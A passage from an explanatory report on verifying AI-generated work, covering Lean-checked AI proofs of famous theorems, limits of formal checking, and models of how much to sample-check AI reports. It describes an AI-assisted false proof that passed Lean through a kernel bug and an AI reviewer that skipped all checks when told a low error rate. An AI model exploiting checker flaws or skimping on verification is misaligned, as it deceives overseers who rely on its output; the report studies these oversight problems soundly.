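False flags also make up a larger share of all flags when a document has fewer errors. The 53 false flags in the 60 papers average about 0.9 per paper. If a checker raised false flags at that rate and caught 60 percent of errors, most of its flags on reports with a single error would be false. A manager who has looked into several false flags in a row may well dismiss the next flag, even if it correctly identifies the missing purchase price.

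## Computer-checked proofs too long to read

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, although no person had read the whole proof. It is about 17 million lines long, and one person working full time at ten seconds a line would need more than 23 years to read it. The mathematicians relied on a *proof checker*, a program that tests every logical step of a proof written in its language. AI reviewers would have been a poor substitute for human readers, since they miss many planted errors even in papers of ordinary length.

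### How Lean checks a proof

The checker was Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura. A Lean file can contain both a mathematical statement and a proof of it. A simple theorem from *Lean (proof assistant)*, an encyclopedia article, fits on two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (both : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨both.right, both.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any two statements *p* and *q*, if "*p* and *q*" is true, then "*q* and *p*" is true. It also gives the name `both` to the assumed proof of "*p* and *q*", which has a proof of *p* on the left and a proof of *q* on the right. The second line proves the theorem by putting the two parts of `both` in reverse order.

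A part of Lean called the *kernel* then tests whether the second line proves the first. The theorem requires a proof of *q* followed by a proof of *p*. The second line gives the right part of `both` and then the left part, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, Lean would have found a proof of *p* where it needed a proof of *q*, and would have rejected the theorem. A long proof has many such steps, which can build on theorems Lean has already accepted. The kernel tests the last step as strictly as the first, but a tired human reviewer may not.

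*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), sums up the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is short enough for experts to study closely, and if it works, it doesn't matter whether a proof came from a famous mathematician, a stranger or an AI system.

Lean can also list a theorem's *axioms*, the statements its proof assumes. The two-line example needs none. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard ones, such as the axiom that lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as a new axiom, or by using `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof, but either would show up in the list.

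The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. A separately written checker, nanoda, made that check, but a week-old version of it had a different bug, and the false proof passed both checkers. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Three days later another researcher reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after that report.

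Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its method cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which makes the verification somewhat circular.

Using several checkers helps only if they don't share bugs, just as a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches different errors. One of the four, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had adapted that part of the official code. A false proof would now have to get past several programs, some written independently and in different languages. This is much stronger protection than a single kernel, though some risk remains.

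### What people still have to read

A proof that Lean accepts may prove something other than what its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A person therefore has to read the statement.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily a statement can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

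This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number qualifies, so the theorem would be true simply because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and that Lean had accepted the proof would think Fermat's problem was solved.

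The reader also needs to know what each term in the statement means. Many standard definitions are in Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean that human experts have checked carefully. When Mathlib lacks the definitions, the reader has much more to read. Buzzard found that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

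Buzzard gives a second example from the company Axiom, which used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

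This evidence helps rule out some mistakes. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. The evidence is weaker against a definition that is too broad, because an entry that accidentally admitted every finite group would make the classification trivial to prove. Somebody should therefore read the 5,600 lines, which are a small part of the more than 250,000 lines of code that the statement's file draws on.

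### Fermat's Last Theorem

The usual way of checking a proof is slow, but it can work. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of the Lean version. Wiles took about a year to repair it, working part of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of earlier work.

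In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

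The agents made mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, after another agent objected, one of them realised that it had approved a false lemma, a minor theorem meant to support a larger one. In an ordinary paper, such an error can get into print if each coauthor relies on the others. Here the error could waste the agents' time but not get into the finished proof, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

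However, passing the checks on the agents' working platform was not enough, because the platform tested each theorem separately and assumed that any other theorems used in its proof were true. Two theorems could in principle have relied on each other, leaving both unproved. When a member of the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, one of the agents replied that it was proved on the platform "pending the independent re-check". This answer was more careful than many human sign-offs in consulting and law.

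Anthropic recompiled all the theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later it built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem depended on anything beyond the three standard axioms. Anthropic then ran nanoda and a tool called comparator, which confirms that the theorem in the code exactly matches the one in a separate reference file.

Buzzard leads a multi-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, so he knew the subject well, but he at first thought the email announcing the result came from a crank. Mathematicians who receive a long proof from a stranger usually have to decide whether it is worth months of their time. Because this proof was written in Lean, Buzzard could check it himself by running the code. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says that mathematicians particularly like being able to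 work with people they have never met.

Running it took a powerful computer. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful, and his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled the code and ran comparator, and that "it checks out". Because Anthropic supplied the machine, this check was a little less independent than one run elsewhere, but Anthropic also published the code, so anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check.

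Buzzard did not have to read the 13 million lines to reach this conclusion, or confirm that the cases fit together. He notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, and that an earlier Lean project had covered the smaller ones. A human referee could overlook an exponent that neither covered, but Lean would not have accepted the full theorem with one missing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

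On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published only the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The statement was short, and other people had written and published it before Alpöge had a proof, so nobody could have changed it to fit his argument. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it to Mathlib in the refereed paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In words, if the function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

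The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their joint statement answers four questions that Buzzard proposed in his November post for judging AI-generated Lean code.

| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means? | They used the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
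| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | They put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem. |
| Is the proof valid? | They ran the exported proof through Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from other developers. |

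Comparing the statements matters because a large body of code can change what a familiar name or symbol means. A theorem titled "Riemann hypothesis" might then be about some other function. The export contains the proof as plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checkers.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports his own check of the proof. He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the five main theorems, and ran every file through Lean's kernel again. He also used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five depend, and scanned the files for hidden assumptions. The checks found no errors, and the five theorems used only the three standard axioms. The theorems include the original hypothesis and a generalised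 version for a larger family of functions, and Rubinstein explains in words what each one means.

Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Claude was launching other programs, not giving its opinion of the argument, which would have been a concern because a model may miss its own mistakes. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that other people could run them.

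Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used Claude Code for a separate set of checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the failures as well as the successes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. Computers needed minutes or hours to check what Alpöge and Claude had spent weeks working out, whereas ordinary reports take much longer to check than to generate.

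On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein compiled it, checked its axioms and ran it through Lean's kernel again. He then used comparator with six kernels, all of which accepted it, and confirmed that it proved the same five statements. His university's computers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates such a run, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

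At ten seconds a line, reading the shorter version would take about 210 hours. A determined specialist could do that, though following the argument would take far longer.

According to Torres's newsletter, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day Alpöge released his. Alessandro Masullo wrote the draft, which had no Lean version. Within hours, readers using AI models were reporting problems in it. The draft was tiny compared with Alpöge's code, but someone would have to examine each reported problem, and then look for others, before anyone could rely on the result.

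### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, far more than anyone could check quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they presented progress on 372 problems and that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. The cause was a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), and none of the three had come with Lean code, according to Buzzard.

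A sign error is easy to overlook in a long calculation, and everything after it may be wrong. Lean would have rejected the step unless the two signs happened to give the same result. But only about 45 percent of the papers came with any Lean code, so readers had to check the rest. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the other papers, since few people could have read more than a small part of the collection by then.

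Lean code attached to a paper does not guarantee the paper's main result either. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that the code for about 38 did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects it published some formalisations before they were finished. A reader who saw the code beside the paper could still easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

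As of 12 November, nobody had systematically asked Buzzard's four questions about the collection. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but a reader who wanted to rely on one of the results would have had to do this work or wait for someone else to do it.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group, set up a procedure for revising the papers, and intends to improve their explanations and citations in future releases. These measures help readers report errors but don't include payment for finding them.

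A Lean proof can settle a famous question and still cover less than the papers that accompany it. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's finer, smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and that claim needs a separate check.

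The prose proof may also differ from the Lean proof even when both reach the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite. They argue that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. An AI translating a faulty step into Lean may replace it with a different step that works. The theorem is then proved, but a mathematician who learns the method from the prose proof could still learn a mistake.

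Bastounis and his coauthors also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in every possible text. The problem is even harder, in a technical sense, than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so an expert can still compare one clear sentence with one line of Lean. Their examples of actual mistranslations are a better reason to ask separately whether the theorem is true and whether the paper explains why.

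### Correct but not understood

For some purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. Many papers prove results that hold "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop the condition without understanding Alpöge's proof. But they also read proofs for ideas they can use on other problems. As Torres reports, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that working out the main ideas would take years.

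Rubinstein has begun writing an explanation of the proof for the original hypothesis, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to one central inequality and two estimates. The inequality depends on 13 further assumptions, none of which the draft proves in full. The explanation still has to be checked like any other prose, because it could contain errors even though the theorem is right.

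Buzzard is blunter about the Fermat proof, writing that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem was true, and he thinks the Lean version faithfully follows the early literature without adding to it. In his opinion, it does show that AI can now formalise thousands of pages of existing mathematics in days. He expects this to make refereeing less painful and to reveal where papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down properly.

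His own project continues, because a finished proof was only part of its purpose. He had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Claude's code is a poor substitute for either. Two weeks after the run, Claude said the proof was not readable as mathematics. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files were exact repeats of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

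Poor organisation also makes the code hard to maintain. An update to Lean and Mathlib required changes to 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. The kernel can't help with poor organisation, because it accepts any valid proof, however clumsy.

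Theorem names can also mislead readers. Claude's code includes well-known theorems by Wiles, Ribet and others, but proves only the special cases the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems. Someone who searched the code for "Ribet" and missed the warning could misstate what was proved, even though Lean had checked the proof.

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding the result. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

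The video restores a little of the effort that writing a paper used to take. An author who can't follow the proof will find it harder to explain on camera than to upload. But the author could read a script written by AI, and reviewers can't question a recording. A ten-minute conversation with a reviewer would be a better test, but it would take time that reviewers lack.

Publishing names gives authors a reason to be careful, since anyone who finds a flaw can see who submitted the paper. The five-paper limit stops one person from sending dozens of papers but has little effect on anyone else. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received, though there might have been more without the limit.

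### Why Lean can't check most reports

Lean can check part of a report on switching to electric buses. Suppose a diesel bus costs $250,000 to buy and $60,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $450,000 and $45,000 a year. Over 12 years, the diesel bus costs $970,000 and the electric bus $990,000. Now suppose the report's definition of "total cost" leaves out the purchase price of the electric bus. Its total cost falls to $540,000, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it is cheaper under that definition.

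Anyone who read the definition would probably spot the missing price. A formal version could therefore help by bringing the assumptions together in one place. But Lean could not establish that a bus costs $450,000 or that its battery lasts 12 years. Those figures depend on manufacturers' quotes, test results and guesses about the future, and somebody has to judge how good they are.

The Riemann proof suits Lean because its statement fits on one line and all the difficulty is in the 17 million lines that prove it. A consultant's report may have only a page of arithmetic but hundreds of sentences that make separate claims about costs, routes, suppliers and the weather. A formal version would need a statement for each claim, so people would have to read about as much as they would in the original report.

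Many of the claims would also be hard to translate. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but a bus company may have no exact definition of "reliable in winter". It could choose one, such as completing 98 percent of scheduled trips on days below freezing, but the manager would then need to question that choice. Writers can set out their claims and evidence in a more structured form without using Lean. This makes the claims easier to check but doesn't prove them.

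Omissions would remain as well. If the report omits the depot's grid connection, its formal version will too, and Lean will still accept every calculation in it.

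## How much to check: sampling, stakes and length

Most managers can't run a report through Lean or read every page, so they have to decide how many of its claims to check. Two papers from October 2026 address that decision. One calculates how much a reader learns from checking a few claims at random, and the other calculates when checking takes more time than it saves.

### What a clean sample tells the reader

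Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, treat a document as a list of *n* claims, and the reader checks *b* of them at random. The document is either sound, with no false claims, or flawed, with *f* false ones. It passes if the reader finds no false claims among those checked. A sound document always passes, so the check's usefulness depends on how often a flawed one also passes.

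Suppose the consultant sends a short version of the bus report with 40 claims, two of them false, and the manager checks five. There are 658,008 ways to choose five claims from 40, and 501,942 of them avoid both false claims. Writing C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*, the chance that a flawed document passes is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*) = C(38, 5) / C(40, 5) = 501,942 / 658,008 ≈ 0.763.

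Suppose the manager began by thinking the report was as likely to be sound as flawed. Out of 1,000 such reports, all 500 sound ones would pass, and so would about 381 of the flawed ones. A pass therefore raises the manager's confidence that the report is sound from 50 percent to 500 / 881, or 56.7 percent. At five minutes a claim, the check takes 25 minutes.

The same effort achieves almost nothing in a longer document. If the full report has 400 claims and the same two are false, five clean checks raise the manager's confidence to only 50.6 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 267 checks and more than 22 hours. The 40-claim version needs 27 checks for the same confidence, or two and a quarter hours. In both cases the manager has to check about two-thirds of the claims, because the false ones could be anywhere.

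Bańka and Chudziak also give an approximation for large documents. For this target, it is (*n* / *f*) × ln 9, which assumes that the reader checks only a small share of the claims. The exact formula is safer, because the approximation gives 439 checks for the 400-claim report.

Sampling works much better when errors are common. If ten of a report's 400 claims were false, checking about 80 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. A sample can therefore show that a report is careless, but it is a poor way to find the last few errors in a good one.

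How much confidence the manager needs depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound report brings a gain *G* and accepting a flawed one causes a loss *L*, accepting makes sense when the probability that the report is sound is at least *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, that probability must be at least 90 percent. If the probability is 57 percent, the manager should accept the report only if the loss is at most 1.3 times the gain.

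To test the formula, Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims already labelled as supported by evidence or not. For each setting, they built 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed documents and simulated 20 partial checks of each. When five claims were checked per document and each flawed document contained two false claims, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the pass rate of flawed documents from 22 to 88 percent. The probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82 to 53 percent. The overall pass rate rose from 61 to 94 percent, so an organisation that tracked only that rate would have thought its documents were improving.

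The simulated checker read the labels, so the content of the claims made no difference. The test confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how errors are spread through real AI-written reports or whether people would recognise them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the manager's checking is perfect. Participants in one of the experiments on displays accepted almost half of the wrong answers they examined. If the manager overlooks half of the false claims they check, then checking all 400 claims still leaves a one-in-four chance of missing both false ones, and the manager's confidence can't rise above 80 percent.

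The calculation also keeps the number of errors fixed as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak instead made a fifth of the claims false at every length, the probability that a passing document was sound fell only from 82 to 76 percent. Longer reports probably contain more errors, but that also makes them less likely to be error-free. If one claim in 200 is false, 82 percent of 40-claim reports have no false claims, compared with 13 percent of 400-claim reports. Assuming that both start with a 50 percent chance of being sound therefore favors the long report.

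### When checking costs more than it saves

Lijo looks at the same decision from the side of time. In his model, someone receives a draft from an AI system and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. The model has four inputs:

- *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- *k* is the average number of minutes of checking it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the checker has found.
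- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error later costs, whoever has to deal with it.

In the first minute, the checker has a chance of about *q* / *k* of finding an error. Finding one avoids the later cost *c* but requires the repair *R*, so it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending if (*q* / *k*) × (*c* − *R*) is more than 1, which means that checking pays only when

*q* > *k* / (*c* − *R*).

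In Lijo's example, an error in a draft takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it is missed. The checker saves time overall by not checking if fewer than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent, of drafts contain an error.

Above the threshold, the checker should continue until another minute is no longer worth it. Lijo assumes that an error still in the draft is equally likely to turn up in each further minute, so the chance that it remains hidden after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/*k*). The best time to stop is when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to the threshold:

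*t* = *k* × ln(*q* / threshold).

| Drafts containing an error | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A better AI system therefore saves the checker time without reducing escaped errors, until it is good enough that nobody should check its drafts. When drafts improve from 10 percent faulty to 2 percent, a sensible checker stops eight minutes earlier and lets through as many errors as before. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape. If clearer sourcing cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to two, the threshold would fall to 0.34 percent, and so would the share of errors that escape.

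The constant escape rate depends on Lijo's assumptions that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work and that the checker knows the true error rate. If the checker stops after finding one error, the escape rate falls from 0.84 percent when 2 percent of drafts are faulty to 0.60 percent when 30 percent are, so slightly more errors would escape with a better AI system. Nobody has yet tested with human checkers whether the escape rate stays constant as AI systems improve.

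A checker who trusts the system too much does more damage than one who trusts it too little by the same factor. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain an error but the checker believes it is 1 percent. The checker saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, 8.5 percent instead of 0.85 percent. The time later lost to those extra errors exceeds the time saved by 33.5 minutes per draft. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold spends an extra 11.5 minutes per draft but saves 4.5 minutes by catching more errors, for a net loss of 7 minutes. Lijo's general formula for the loss is *k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where *m* is the factor by which the checker underestimates the error rate.

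Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the same kind of nine-figure brief that the smaller Haiku model had written without mistakes, but this time he planted a wrong figure in 30 percent of the drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the 40. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in later errors.

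Skipping the lookups would have been right if the error rate had really been 3 percent, and the reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified, but wrong figures still got through in 17.5 percent of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing. Anyone who sets up an AI reviewer should therefore be very careful about telling it how reliable the writer is.

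The reviewer nearly always looked up all nine figures or none, although under the formula, checking should increase with the error rate. A single lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors, so a brief check would sometimes have been useful. The reviewer was a single AI model with its costs written into its instructions, and people may respond quite differently.

### Proving that nobody needs to check

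It is hard to find out whether a system is below Lijo's threshold. If 0.85 percent of drafts were faulty, the chance of auditing *N* drafts and finding them all clean would be (1 − 0.0085)^*N*. To get that chance below 5 percent, and so have 95 percent confidence before it stopped checking, a firm would need about 350 thorough audits of the same kind of document without finding an error. At one report a month, that would take 29 years, and the firm would have replaced the AI system long before then.

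Cheap, frequent tasks require fewer clean audits. In Lijo's experiment, the 4.5 percent threshold required only about 67, so Haiku's 140 clean briefs were enough to justify skipping the review. Lijo warns that this conclusion is a little generous because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings.

Similarly, Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that as a system makes fewer errors, an auditor needs more examples with known answers to tell whether its stated confidence is justified. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the auditor needs on the order of 1,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of that size at all. For one test with 14,042 questions, Wang calculates that an auditor could measure accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points but calibration only to within about 2.8.

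A second AI system can't replace these audits if it sees only the questions and answers. Wang proves that an AI judge with no known answers to compare with can badly misjudge another model's calibration, however many cases it examines. This is a worst-case result, and an AI reviewer that opens the original sources does have something to compare with. But a firm still shouldn't count a second model's approval as one of its 352 audits.

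### When not reading is rational

The two October papers are consistent once the reader's starting confidence is taken into account. Bańka and Chudziak's 50 percent applies to a reader who knows almost nothing about the writer's reliability. A reader who knows that only 0.85 percent of such documents are flawed starts at 99.15 percent, and five clean checks of a 40-claim document raise that to 99.35 percent. The checks are barely worth making because nearly all of this reader's confidence already comes from earlier audits.

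How much to check depends more on length and stakes than on small improvements in accuracy. Suppose the 400-claim bus report contains a serious error. At five minutes a claim, finding it takes about 1,000 minutes on average, or $1,000 if the reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute. If the error would cost the company only $600 to fix later, the search isn't worthwhile, even if every report contains one. The same is true of many background papers that support no particular decision, and people are right to leave them unread or not to commission them.

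If the error leads the company to buy the wrong fleet and lose $2 million, Lijo's threshold becomes 1,000 / 2,000,000, or one report in 2,000. Showing that the AI system is that reliable would take almost 6,000 clean audits of similar reports. No bus company will have that evidence, so someone has to check the report before the company buys the buses.

The amount of checking that saves the most time can also differ between the person who checks and the people who lose time to missed errors. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes up ten hours in total. If the employee who sent the draft loses only one of those hours, the employee's own threshold is 5 / (60 − 10), or 10 percent. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of drafts, the employee saves time by checking nothing, and all the errors reach colleagues. An employee who lost all ten hours would check for about nine minutes and let through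 errors in 0.85 percent of drafts.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in more detail. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and verify the result. The worker chooses whichever is personally best, while the employer sees only the outcome. In the model, a slight difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to verify carefully and the other to stop verifying altogether. A better AI system can even make some workers' output worse, because they start delegating tasks they used to do well.

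This result is theoretical and uses parameters the researchers chose, but it adds to the experiments on overreliance because the workers in the model aren't biased and may know exactly how often the AI is wrong. Warning them about automation bias would therefore do nothing. The employer would have to change the consequences workers face for missing an error, or give them time to check and reward them for it.

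### Checking the important claims first

A reader with limited time would do better to start with the claims most likely to be wrong and most harmful if they are. Random sampling is as likely to pick a postcode as a purchase price, even though a wrong price would usually do more harm.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested two ways of setting that order. They prepared 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 to be reviewed. One method ranked answers only by how likely they were to be wrong. The other used a score:

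review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review.

With both methods, nearly all 144 reviews went to wrong answers, and about 60 percent of the wrong answers went unreviewed, the lowest share possible with that many reviews. But the second method selected about 102 errors that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 for the first. After those corrections, 72 percent of all errors remained with the second method and 88 percent with the first.

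The second method achieved this partly by skipping serious errors. It reviewed 56 of the 60 wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that stretched a finding beyond the evidence. It also skipped 75 of the 120 wrong conclusions. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, the second method did worse than the first.

A manager who finds an overstated claim can delete it or refuse to rely on it, even without knowing the correct version. The study gave no credit for doing so. A wrong number is easy to fix because the right one is in the table, but ease of repair should therefore matter little when the decision is expensive. If the bus report applies a battery study from a mild climate to a cold city, the manager needs to know that before anyone fixes a miscopied mileage figure.

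Suppose 20 of the 400 claims determine the cost comparison, including the purchase prices, the electricity tariff and the battery's life. The manager can check all 20 in an hour and 40 minutes. A random sample of 20 claims would have only a 5 percent chance of including any particular one of them. It's still worth sampling some of the other 380, since widespread errors there would suggest carelessness everywhere. If one in 20 of those claims is wrong, 20 random checks have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error. Random sampling also stops the consultant from taking care only with the claims the manager always checks.

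Someone who understands the decision has to choose the 20 claims. They can choose only from what the report contains, so the list can't include the missing grid connection. An AI system could propose the list, but a person should at least compare it with what they expect to matter.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that sets a fixed percentage of AI output to check for each type of task. Students verify every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory. When a tool extracts data from papers it has retrieved, they check a quarter of the results, drawn from each category of data.

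Bańka and Chudziak's formula can be used to estimate how well the second rule works. If two of 400 extracted entries are wrong, a random check of 100 misses both 56 percent of the time, and finding no errors raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 64 percent. If ten are wrong, the check misses them all only about 5 percent of the time. An advantage of the rule is that the sample grows with the document. It should expose a tool that makes many errors, but it isn't enough when a single wrong entry, such as a drug dose, could change the result.

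### Writing less

Bańka and Chudziak suggest that organisations either check more as documents grow or limit their length. A limit is attractive because much of a long AI-written document may be correct but unnecessary. In their model, such padding removes no errors but makes a flawed document more likely to pass. At five minutes a claim, the manager could check all 40 claims in a short report in three hours and 20 minutes, instead of estimating from a sample.

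Cutting text can also remove evidence or warnings. The claim that electric buses are cheaper "if the battery lasts 12 years" takes more checking than the claim that they are cheaper, but it is better because it states the assumption. The consultant should cut background that doesn't affect the decision and keep the assumptions. A page limit alone may not encourage that.

Patent applicants have adapted to such limits. Naito notes that the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth and each page beyond the thirty-fifth. After it introduced excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but hardly for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. AI can squeeze a long report into ten dense pages in seconds. It is therefore better to limit the number of claims a reader would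 have to check than the number of pages, although someone has to count the claims.

### Recording how the argument fits together

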